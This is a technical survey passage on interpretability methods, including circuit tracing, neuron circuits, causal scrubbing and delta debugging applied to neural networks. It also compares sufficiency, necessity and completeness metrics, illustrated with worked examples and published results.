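A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so it can replace the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers.

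Circuit tracing follows a model's computation on a single prompt. The researcher replaces the MLPs with transcoders and fixes the attention weights, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values on that prompt. Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is then the product of its activation and a fixed weight. The result is a graph with thousands of weighted arrows, which the researcher prunes and sorts into groups. Because the graph describes the substitute network, the researcher has to confirm it with interventions on the original model.

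In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found separate groups of features that represented Dallas, represented Texas and promoted the answer "Austin", as if the model had worked out the state first.

### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

More recent evidence suggests that researchers gave up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed. It used the neurons' activations instead and tested them on the verb task in Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". The circuits were about 100 times smaller than those made from MLP outputs.

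Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, a better attribution method, closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. Integrated gradients had needed ten backward passes and gave noisy scores. RelP, which is related to layer-wise relevance propagation, treats each non-linear step as linear for the given input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the choice of verb almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it.

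The same study repeated the Dallas question with neurons, in a version of Llama trained for chat. An automatic search returned 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of the other groups also changed the answer as expected, except for the group related to the word "state", which had no effect on the top answer. In most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state.

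These results show that a small circuit doesn't require learned features, but not that each neuron has only one job. The analysis also depended on human judgement, since the researchers set the threshold for inclusion, excluded 12 neurons by hand, and relied on a language model's descriptions to choose the 23. They concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

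### Testing a whole hypothesis

A circuit shows which parts matter but not what they compute. To test a claim about the computation, a researcher writes the claim as a small model with named variables and states where in the network each variable is. In the verb example, the hypothesis could be that the network stores the subject's number in a certain head and uses it to choose the verb.

Causal abstraction requires the hypothesis and the network to give the same output after matching interventions. Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. For example, they run the network on "The keys to the cabinet" but give the head its activation from "The dog near the trees". They make the matching change in the hypothesis by setting the subject's number to singular. If the hypothesis is right, both produce "is". The score is the percentage of swaps on which the two outputs agree.

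Distributed alignment search looks for a direction, or a few directions, in a layer's activations that hold the variable, since the variable may not occupy a whole head or a set of neurons. It uses gradient descent to find a rotation of the layer's coordinates in which swapping a few coordinates has the effect that the hypothesis predicts. The network's weights don't change, but the search is flexible enough that its results need to be checked against networks that never learned the task.

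Causal scrubbing instead makes only the swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a head carries only the subject's number, replacing its activation on one sentence with a plural subject with its activation on another should not change the network's performance. Scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network, using activations from inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Where the hypothesis implies that an activation is irrelevant, the replacement comes from a random input. The hypothesis is considered better if the network keeps more of its performance after these replacements.

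*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. The network with two interchangeable heads, A and B, is a simple example. It writes "are" if either head signals a plural. Suppose someone wrongly proposes that it writes "are" only if both do.

Causal scrubbing accepts this hypothesis. On a plural sentence, it replaces each head's activation with one from another plural sentence, so both heads still signal a plural and the network still outputs "are". The same holds for singular sentences, so performance doesn't fall. An interchange intervention, however, can give head A a singular value while head B keeps its plural one. The hypothesis then predicts "is", but the network outputs "are". If half the sentences are plural, swapping one head's activation between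 random sentences produces the predicted output only 50% of the time, so the interchange test rejects the hypothesis.

The methods disagree because the "either" and "both" hypotheses differ only when the heads conflict, and scrubbing never creates a conflict. It tests whether the hypothesis leaves out information that matters, but not whether it correctly combines the information it includes. In another respect, scrubbing is stricter than ordinary interchange interventions. It treats each route through the network separately, so a part that feeds two later parts can send them values from different inputs. This can expose mistakes that ordinary interchange interventions miss.

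In practice, both methods compare only final outputs, so they test behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. If a network always writes "are", any hypothesis that outputs "are" passes both tests, whatever its intermediate steps.

### Answers and human choices

Every method in this tradition requires a behaviour, a metric and a set of inputs. The table lists the other choices that people make.

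| Method | Form of the answer | Further choices |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | A measured effect for each part | Parts, pairs of inputs, direction of the swap |
| Attribution patching | An estimated effect for each part | The same, and when to correct or check an estimate |
| Search by hand | A circuit with a role for each head | Which leads to follow, how to group and name the heads |
| ACDC | A set of connections | Threshold, order of removal, replacement values |
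| Edge Pruning | A set of connections | Training objective, target size, replacement values |
| Circuit tracing | A weighted graph of features for one prompt | Design of the transcoder, pruning threshold, names and groups of features |
| Neuron circuits | A ranking or weighted graph of neurons | Attribution method, threshold, exclusions, descriptions |
| Interchange interventions | Percentage of swaps that a hypothesis predicts | The hypothesis and the location of its variables |
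| Distributed alignment search | Directions that hold a variable, with the same percentage | The hypothesis, the layer to search, the number of directions |
| Causal scrubbing | Share of performance that survives | The hypothesis and how to divide up the network |

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test an existing hypothesis, so in a comparison across traditions they are more useful as tests of other methods' explanations than as competing methods. Distributed alignment search can discover where a model represents a variable, but the researcher must specify the variable first.

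## Methods from software analysis

ACDC finds a circuit by deleting connections one at a time and restoring those that are necessary for the network's behaviour. Programmers have long searched for the causes of failures in a similar way, often deleting large groups of parts at once to save time. They also use methods that delete nothing, such as slicing, which follows the dependences between a program's statements, and fault localisation, which compares the statements that run in passing and failing tests.

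### Static and dynamic slicing

A static slicer works backwards from the chosen variable and line. It adds every statement that could have set the variable, every statement that could have set the values those statements use, and every condition that decides whether one of these statements runs, until there is nothing left to add.

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, use a short program as an example:

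1. Set the sum to 0 and the product to 1.
2. Read two numbers, a and b.
3. While a is no greater than b, add a to the sum, multiply the product by a, and increase a by 1.
4. Print the sum and the product.

The static slice for the sum leaves out the statements about the product. It keeps everything else, because a, b and the loop's condition determine which numbers the program adds.

A dynamic slice covers a single run. If a is 5 and b is 0, the loop body never executes, so the dynamic slice for the sum contains only the statement that sets it to 0. A basic dynamic slicer also leaves out the loop condition, even though the sum would have changed if the condition had been true.

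Neither kind of slicer checks whether a dependence affects the result. Cleve and Zeller ran the program with a = 0 and b = 5, so the first multiplication made the product 0 and the other five changed nothing. A dynamic slice would still contain all six, because each uses the result of the one before. Cleve and Zeller skipped statements during the run and checked whether the program still printed the correct product. They needed only one multiplication and the statement that prints the result. They argue that analysis can rule out possible causes, but that confirming a cause requires testing.

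The replacement value matters here too. The shortened run never reads a value into `a`, but the program is written in Perl, which treats a variable without a value as 0, and 0 happens to be the right number. In a language that stopped with an error when a variable had no value, the statement that reads `a` would have seemed essential.

Dynamic slicing can remove little from most transformers because they perform the same operations for every input of a given length. Methods that delete parts and test the result are more useful for neural networks.

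### Fault localisation

Spectrum-based fault localisation needs a set of tests and a record of which statements each test runs. A statement is suspicious if it runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones. The Ochiai formula, a common way to score this, is

suspiciousness = f / √(F × (f + p))

where f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the statement, and F is the total number of failing tests.

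Suppose a program chooses a verb for a noun. It starts with "is", switches to "are" if the noun ends in "s", and switches back to "is" if the noun is on a list of irregular nouns. The list contains "news", which is singular, but also "children" and "mice", so the last switch is a mistake.

| Statement | key (pass) | keys (pass) | news (pass) | children (fail) | mice (fail) | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
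| Start with "is" | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | 0.63 |
| Switch to "are" | – | Runs | Runs | – | – | 0 |
| Switch back to "is" | – | – | Runs | Runs | Runs | 0.82 |
| Print the verb | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | 0.63 |

The faulty statement runs in the two failing tests and one passing test, so it scores 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82, the highest in the program.

The score measures a correlation, as a tuning curve does. If the program also recorded each irregular noun in a log, the harmless logging statement would run in the same three tests and also score 0.82. Two statements that always run together will get the same score however many tests are added, but deleting one and rerunning the tests can show whether it causes the failures. In a network, every neuron has an activation on every input, so a researcher would also have to decide how large an activation counts as running. A formula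 that finds planted bugs may also do less well on real ones.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging shortens a failing input by deleting parts of it and rerunning the program. In an example from The Debugging Book, Python reports an error for "1 + 2 * 3 / 0", and delta debugging reduces this to "3/0". The user supplies only the failing input and a test for whether the failure still occurs.

Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, sets out the algorithm:

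1. Divide the input into two pieces.
2. Test each piece alone. If one still causes the failure, discard the rest and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, delete each piece in turn and test what remains. If the failure still occurs, make the deletion permanent and return to step 2 with the remaining pieces.
4. If no deletion works, divide the input into twice as many pieces and return to step 2. Stop if the pieces are already single parts.

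The result is 1-minimal, because the algorithm stops only after it has tried to delete every remaining part by itself.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version to explain vision models. It skips step 2 and starts again with two pieces after every successful deletion. The paper's example has eight parts, and the model's prediction depends only on parts 2 and 4.

| Test | Parts deleted | Parts kept | Same prediction? |
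|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | No |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | No |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | No |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | Yes |
| 6 | 2, 3 | 4 | No |
| 7 | 4 | 2, 3 | No |
| 8 | 2 | 3, 4 | No |
| 9 | 3 | 2, 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | No |

Tests 8 and 10 repeat tests 3 and 6, so a program that stores its results needs to run only nine. Trying the eight parts one by one would have taken eight tests, so delta debugging saves no tests here. It saves many when the input is large and few parts matter, because the early tests can remove thousands of parts at once.

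Zeller proves that the original algorithm needs at most 2 log₂ n tests for n parts if one part causes the failure and every set that contains this part also fails. For 1,000 parts, this is about 20 tests. The worst case is n² + 3n tests, or just over a million for 1,000 parts.

Real cases fall in between. Zeller reduced a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. A C program that crashed a compiler took 733 tests to shrink from 755 characters to 77, because many deletions left something that was no longer valid C. Grouping related parts reduces such wasted tests. Cleve and Zeller searched 8,721 changes to a debugging program for the one that had broken it. They needed 470 tests without grouping, 289 after grouping the changes by file and directory, and 97 after grouping them by function. The equivalent in a network would be to try deleting layers or groups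 of related heads before single heads.

The result also depends on how strict the test is. When Zeller accepted any crash of the program FLEX, the shortest failing input had 2,121 characters. When he also required the crash to happen at the same point in the program, the shortest input had 6,749. The 2,121-character input probably caused a different failure.

If a similar input works correctly, the algorithm can search for the difference that causes the failure. It cuts parts from the failing input and adds parts to the working one until the two are almost the same. *Automated Debugging* (Zeller, 2001) used this method to trace the Mozilla crash in seven tests to a single character, the angle bracket that turns the word SELECT into an HTML tag. Activation patching also uses pairs of inputs to isolate the cause of a difference in behavior.

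*Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) lists the assumptions behind delta debugging, including monotonicity and unambiguity, and notes that they may not hold in practice. Monotonicity means that adding parts to a failing input never removes the failure. Unambiguity means that if two sets of parts each cause the failure, the parts they share also cause it. Networks can easily violate both. A head that pushes against the right answer violates monotonicity, and two interchangeable heads violate unambiguity, since either preserves the behaviour but they have no parts in common. Delta debugging still returns a 1-minimal set, but the set can depend on the order of the tests, and a smaller one may exist.

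### Shortcuts in models of code

Researchers apply delta debugging to a neural network by preserving the network's prediction where they would normally preserve a program's failure. *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) reduced a model's inputs this way. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, did the same with a tool called SIVAND, which they tested on four models of code. Two suggest a name for a method (a named block of code), and the other two detect variables used in the wrong place.

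SIVAND deleted most of the code without changing the predictions. On average, it removed 61% to 62% of the tokens for the naming models. For the two models that look for misused variables, it removed 94% and 89% of the tokens it was allowed to delete. Each search tried about 350 shortened programs for the naming models, but only about 37 of these were valid code. For the other models, each search tried about 240. SIVAND removed as much code when the original prediction was wrong as when it was correct.

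In one example, the model correctly named a method from an Android app "onCreate". A programmer could have recognised the method from several Android commands in the code. SIVAND removed all of them and left little more than a call to another method named "onCreate", but the model's confidence fell only from 1.0 to 0.79. The model could therefore get the right answer by copying a name already in the code.

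Rabin and colleagues conclude that such models learn shortcuts. There is strong evidence that a shortcut is enough, but weaker evidence that the model relied on it for the original code, where it may also have used the Android commands. In the three models with attention, the remaining tokens overlapped by 64% to 86% with the tokens that received the most attention, so using attention weights would have given a similar but not identical result.

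### DD-CAM and vision models

DD-CAM, a method by Khadka and colleagues, applies delta debugging to parts inside vision models. In convolutional networks, which detect local patterns across an image, the parts are the grids of neurons in the last convolutional layer. In vision transformers, they are the image patches that enter the last block of the network. DD-CAM sets parts to zero and looks for a 1-minimal set that preserves the predicted class, meaning that removing any single part from the set would change the prediction. It then combines these parts into a heat map, weighting each by how much the class's score falls without it.

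DD-CAM was compared with seven other ways of making class activation maps, including Grad-CAM, on eight models and 2,000 photographs. Each method was scored on six measures, and the scores were averaged within each of three groups of models. DD-CAM had the best average in 15 of the 18 resulting evaluations.

| Exception | Best method | Its score | DD-CAM's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of the map, convolutional networks with non-linear final layers (lower is better) | Layer-CAM | 0.188 | 0.217 |
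| Complexity of the map, vision transformers (lower is better) | XGrad-CAM | 0.118 | 0.201 |
| Combined score, vision transformers (higher is better) | Score-CAM | 0.810 | 0.799 |

Layer-CAM and XGrad-CAM did worse than DD-CAM on the other measures in those groups. But some of DD-CAM's wins were very narrow, such as 0.3120 against 0.3113 on one measure. DD-CAM also took over 60 times as long as Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks with a linear final layer.

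Khadka and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP, arguing that perturbation-based measures are not directly compatible with methods that score the input. This is unconvincing, because the measures work by keeping or covering the regions that a heat map highlights, and LIME and SHAP can produce heat maps too. The results show that DD-CAM does well among class activation methods, but not how it compares with feature attribution more generally.

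In a second test, on 1,000 chest X-rays, DD-CAM's maps overlapped more with the regions radiologists had marked than any other method's did, scoring 0.263 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.181 for the next-best method. This is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness, because a model may base its diagnosis on something outside the marked region.

### Can a single pass guarantee 1-minimality?

Three of the eight models have a linear final layer, so each part adds a fixed amount to every class's score. For these models, Khadka and colleagues replace the full search with a single pass, in which they test each part once and delete it if the prediction stays the same. They claim the result is still 1-minimal because the parts contribute independently.

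A small example shows that this is wrong. With two classes, the decision margin is the predicted class's score minus the other class's score, and the prediction stays the same while the margin is above 0. If three parts contribute +1.5, +3 and −4 to the margin, the margin is 0.5.

| Part tested | Margin without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | −1 | Keep |
| +3 | −2.5 | Keep |
| −4 | 4.5 | Delete |

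The pass ends with +1.5 and +3. This set is not 1-minimal, because deleting +1.5 would now leave a margin of 3. The first part was needed only while the third, which lowered the margin, was still in the set.

A single pass works if no part counts against the prediction, because deletions then never raise the margin. Otherwise, the researcher can repeat the pass until it deletes nothing, which takes more tests. If there are only two classes, one pass is enough when it tests the parts in order from the most negative contribution to the most positive. In the example, this order removes −4 and +1.5 and keeps only +3.

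Because of this mistake, DD-CAM's heat maps for these three models may include parts that the prediction doesn't need. The full search used for the other five models doesn't have this problem. The mistake doesn't invalidate DD-CAM's scores, which measure the heat maps it produced.

### Proof instead of sampling

Delta debugging tests a set of parts with one replacement value, such as zero. Even a method that samples many values could miss one that changes the prediction. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines sufficiency more strictly for input features. A set is sufficient if fixing its features guarantees the same prediction for every combination of values the other features can take within a chosen distance of the original input.

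One way to prove this is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. In one example, a small network has three inputs with the values 0, 1 and 1. The researcher fixes the second and third inputs and lets the first vary from 0 to 1. A neuron with the weights 2, 2 and 1 then receives at least 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 and at most 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Carrying the ranges through the network gives a score of 15 to 22 for one class and 46 to 55 for the other. These scores don't overlap, so no value of the first input in that range can change the prediction.

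Bassan and colleagues also test each feature in a single pass, but their definition makes this valid. Fixing an extra feature only reduces the cases the guarantee has to cover, so it can never break the guarantee. A feature the pass had to keep therefore remains essential after later deletions.

They compared their method with two that rely on sampling, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three datasets.

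| Dataset | Anchors: sufficient | SIS: sufficient | Proof: sufficient | Average time for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25% | 22% | 100% | 2 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 3% | 0% | 100% | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 17% | 6% | 100% | 2 hours 51 minutes |

The sampling methods were not designed to guarantee sufficiency for every possible value, which is the standard the comparison applies. But the comparison shows that an explanation that passes a sampled test is far from guaranteed to meet that standard. Anchors took about a second or less per image.

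These times already include a saving of 36% to 56% from trying a smaller network first. The method merges similar neurons to make a network whose output ranges contain those of the original, so any set that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the result for the smaller network is inconclusive, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Even with this saving, proofs remain impractical for the largest current models.

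### Actual causes

A sufficient set keeps a prediction in place, whereas an actual cause is something whose change would have altered it. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, use a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

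1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have changed the outcome, perhaps while some other facts stayed as they were.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The contingency is the set of facts held in place. In one example, a network rates a loan applicant with negative cash flow and no unsecured debt as high risk. In the model of how the applicant's circumstances affect each other, correcting the cash flow would lead to unsecured debt, and the risk rating would stay high. If the researcher corrects the cash flow but holds the debt at its actual value, the risk rating falls. Negative cash flow is therefore an actual cause, even though correcting it without holding the debt fixed doesn't lower the rating. The definition handles one kind of compensation that would mislead researchers in an ordinary lesion study.

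This approach requires a model of how the inputs affect each other. In a case study of food benefits in the United States, treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of reported causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the model. Inside a network, the computation graph gives these dependences exactly, but the size of the search is an obstacle. The new algorithm found every minimal cause in test problems with up to 28 variables, within a limit of three minutes per problem, but even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

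### Reproducing a failure and avoiding it

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for explaining a failure. An engineer who wants to reproduce the failure needs a sufficient explanation, which is a minimal set of conditions that cause it by themselves. An engineer who wants to avoid it needs a necessary explanation, which is a minimal set of changes that prevent it.

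Their example is a self-driving car that crashes on a track with several obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash on an otherwise empty track, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because the second set remains. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, although these two alone would not cause it. (The car hits obstacle 6, so removing that one also works, but this is not informative.)

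"Necessary" describes the pair here, since neither obstacle is necessary by itself. The degree of responsibility turns this into a score for each part:

responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the part)

Obstacles 1 and 3 each score ½. A part that belongs to no necessary explanation scores 0.

Unlike a Shapley value, this score shows whether two attention heads are interchangeable or both needed. If either head alone is enough for the network to write "are", a researcher has to remove both to change the verb, so each has a responsibility of ½. If the network needs both, removing one changes the verb, so each has a responsibility of 1.

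Exact responsibilities take too long to calculate for large systems, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate them from random removals and use the estimates to guide the search for a necessary explanation. In two driving simulators, this always took fewer runs on average than an exhaustive search, by as much as 78% and as little as 5%. They then moved only the obstacles in the explanations to create similar scenes without the crash. These scenes were closer to the original than those from two other methods in almost every setting. In the simpler simulator, random changes avoided the crash just as reliably, so the explanations helped there only by keeping the changes small.

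Delta debugging can search for input that triggers a failure or for settings that prevent it, depending on the test. Zeller first looked for the shortest program that crashed a compiler. He then reversed the test and searched 31 compiler settings for one that prevented the crash. Seven tests found one such setting, and another seven found a second. The short program let the compiler's developers reproduce the fault, and the settings gave users possible ways to avoid it.

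## Measuring sufficiency, necessity and completeness

Researchers can use the same three experiments to score a set of parts identified by any method. They can keep only those parts, remove only those parts, or damage the explanation and the whole system in the same way and check whether they respond alike. The scores depend heavily on how researchers carry out the experiments.

### Three experiments

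Let m(S) be the average value of the metric when the parts in the set S work normally and every other part has its replacement value. Let N be the set of all the parts, E the set that the explanation names, and N∖E the set of parts not in E. Then m(∅) is the average value of the metric when every part has its replacement value.

sufficiency = [m(E) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

necessity = [m(N) − m(N∖E)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

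Suppose the metric is 4 for the intact network, 3 with only the named parts, 3.5 without them and 2 with everything ablated. Sufficiency is then (3 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 50%, and necessity is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2) = 25%.

Researchers call the sufficiency formula normalised recovery. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, uses it to score circuits. A simple ratio of 3 to 4 would give 75%, but the network still reaches 2 with every part ablated, so the named parts restore only half of what ablation removed. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their names circuit is also a simple ratio, so it isn't directly comparable with a normalised score.

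For completeness, the researcher picks a subset K of the named parts and removes it from both the explanation and the network:

gap(K) = | m(E∖K) − m(N∖K) |

An explanation is complete if this gap is small for every possible K. This test can expose an omission that the other two miss. Suppose heads A and B both pass on the information that the subject is plural, either is enough, and a third head, D, uses this information to choose the verb. The proposed circuit {A, D} omits B, but it is still fully sufficient, because A and D produce "are" by themselves, and fully necessary, because the network can't choose the verb without D.

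| Removed from both | Circuit {A, D} | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works |
| A | Fails | Works, using B |
| D | Fails | Fails |
| A and D | Fails | Fails |

Only the removal of A reveals that the circuit has left out B. The circuit {B, D} would pass and fail the same tests.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue that a random sample of subsets gives an unreliable estimate. They instead remove the whole circuit and check that the network can no longer do the task. This is practical, but it tests only the last row of the table, where {A, D} passes.

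### Conflicting names

Yu and colleagues call their removal test "completeness", so the word now has two meanings in work on circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes both meanings and adopts the removal test. In feature attribution, completeness has a third meaning, which is that the scores add up to the change in the output.

| Experiment | Name | Other names |
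|---|---|---|
| Keep only the named parts | Sufficiency | Faithfulness, functional faithfulness |
| Remove only the named parts | Necessity | Comprehensiveness, completeness |
| Remove the same parts from the explanation and the system | Completeness | None in common use |

Papers also use "faithfulness" inconsistently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) keep only the circuit and calculate two scores from the same run. They use "faithfulness" for how closely the circuit's output distribution matches the full model's, and "sufficiency" for the circuit's accuracy. When comparing published scores, it's safer to check the experiment behind each score than to rely on the score's name.

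### AND, OR and additive gates

Sufficiency and necessity come apart because of the way parts combine. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of gate. An AND gate works only if all its inputs are present, an OR gate works if any of them is, and in an additive gate each input contributes its own share. If two heads feed a gate and their shares are equal, an explanation that names just one of them gets these scores:

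| Score | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Necessity | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The smallest set with perfect sufficiency therefore includes every input to the AND and additive gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set with perfect necessity includes every input to the OR and additive gates but only one input to each AND gate. A search that maximises one of these scores while keeping the set small tends to drop parts that matter for the other.

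Most circuit searches use noising, which can miss inputs to OR gates. Chen and colleagues run each search with both noising and denoising. They classify connections found only by noising as AND, only by denoising as OR, and by both as additive. To check this classification on the names task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections to the same gate. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did very little. For additive gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The inputs to OR gates also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

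They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections. The circuits from the combined search were about as sufficient as those from noising alone, and removing the combined-search circuits did more damage. The classification requires the two searches to be equally strict. If one keeps many more connections than the other, some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

Some circuits are not combinations of these three gates, although Chen and colleagues state that all circuits are. In the Space Invaders network, the player froze only when one connection was intact and another was cut, and none of the three gates behaves that way.

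Additive gates can spread a behaviour so widely that no single part seems to matter. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how the language model Qwen3-4B learns invented labels from its prompt. The prompt might label pleasant experiences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then ask for the label of a new sentence. The paper measures the margin, the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. No attention head directly contributes more than 0.2 to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. Removing any one head lowered the margin by at most 0.14, but removing a whole group of "readers", heads that copy the labels of matching examples, lowered it by 0.74.

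In Llama-3.2-3B, none of the 288 heads tested individually changed the margin by more than 0.12. But removing the 24 heads that seemed to hold the margin down raised it by 1.90, compared with 0.12 for 24 random heads. A lesion map made by removing one head at a time would therefore have missed this group almost entirely.

Gao and Gao removed 17 of Qwen's 20 main readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 for one kind of label. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of the loss, so the 17 must carry information that the three lack.

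### 100% sufficiency and 22% comprehensiveness

In *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations*, Mahale (2026) produced explanations of GPT-2 small's answers on the names task, all based on six attention heads, and tested them on 50 sentences. Sufficiency was 100%, but comprehensiveness was 22%. Mahale concludes that the six heads are enough to produce the answer and that backup heads take over when those six are missing.

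Wang and colleagues showed that this network has backup heads, but these scores are weak evidence for them. Mahale calculated the sufficiency score by summing the six heads' individual contributions and dividing by the intact network's logit difference, not by running the network with only those heads. The score therefore assumes that the contributions are additive. By another measure in the same study, based on activation patching, the six heads account for 61.4% of the logit difference.

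The comprehensiveness score of 22% doesn't show that the named heads matter more than others, because removing six randomly chosen heads gave 28.8%. Mahale also combines the two scores into their harmonic mean, which is almost the same for the named heads (36.0%) as for the random ones (35.6%). Reporting only this combined score would have hidden that the named heads did better on one test and worse on the other.

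### Recovery, divergence and accuracy

The metric m can also change which explanation looks best. The logit difference compares two words, accuracy records only which of them ranks higher, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next word:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) is the probability that the intact network gives to the word y, and q(y) is the probability that the network gives to y when only the named parts are kept. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical.

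Suppose that ablating everything makes "are" and "is" equally likely, and that three circuits give the following results. For simplicity, all other words count as a single outcome.

| System | "are" | "is" | Other words | Recovery of logit difference | KL | Right verb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% | 0 | Yes |
| Circuit P | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 100% | 0.45 | Yes |
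| Circuit Q | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −6% | 0.06 | No |
| Circuit R | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 648% | 0.78 | Yes |

Circuit P matches the logit difference exactly, although it gives most of the probability to other words. Circuit Q has by far the lowest divergence but chooses the wrong verb. Circuit R has the highest recovery and the worst divergence.

Yu and colleagues argue for accuracy because a few extreme sentences can dominate an average logit difference, and because KL divergence penalises a circuit for losing abilities unrelated to the task. Their argument is reasonable if the behaviour is only the choice between two verbs, but accuracy is also the most lenient of the three measures. On the names task, requiring circuits to match the probabilities of all next words ruled out many rival circuits that only chose the right name. Chen and colleagues report both accuracy and divergence, which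 is the better practice because a large disagreement between them is informative.

### Areas under curves

A score for one circuit depends on the size at which the researcher stopped adding parts. MIB avoids this by testing circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. If f(k) is the normalised recovery of a circuit with a fraction k of the connections, the two scores are

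CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the recovery curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and perfect recovery, and 0 is best. Two methods with invented results at three sizes show how the scores can disagree:

| Method | Recovery at 0% | Recovery at 50% | Recovery at 100% | CPR | CMD |
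|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

(The areas come from the trapezoidal rule, which MIB also uses.)

Method B does better on CPR because its half-sized circuit performs the task better than the intact network, while Method A does better on CMD because its circuit behaves more like the network. Mueller and colleagues introduced the two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the parts that help with a task, and others wanted to find every part with a strong effect, helpful or harmful. A real method that learns masks to match the network's behaviour likewise did well on CMD but less well on CPR.

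Both areas measure size on a linear scale, so half of the range goes to circuits with more than half of the network's connections, which are too large to explain much. Finding excellent circuits with 1% of the connections improves a method's score little unless its larger circuits are good too. It's therefore worth plotting the whole curve, or at least reporting recovery at a few small sizes.

### Recovery above 100%

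Gao and Gao's circuit for Qwen3-4B performed better than the intact model. They kept 189 of the model's 1,152 attention heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with that head's output on another prompt. They made these replacements only at the last position, where the model gives its answer.

| Change in margin | Labels such as "foo" | Labels such as "zorp" |
|---|---|---|
| 189 named heads kept | +0.89 | +1.26 |
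| Random heads kept | −0.64 | −0.98 |
| No heads kept | −0.69 | −0.95 |

By the formula for normalised recovery, the circuit scores about 230% for both kinds of label.

This is because many of the omitted heads in the later layers act as brakes on the margin. Qwen has about two dozen named brake heads, which write against the most recent label. Removing them nearly triples the margin but leaves the model biased towards that label. The circuit includes these heads but omits the unnamed heads in the later layers, which also lower the margin on balance. An earlier version of the circuit, with 79 heads, fell short of the intact model by 0.28 and 0.47.

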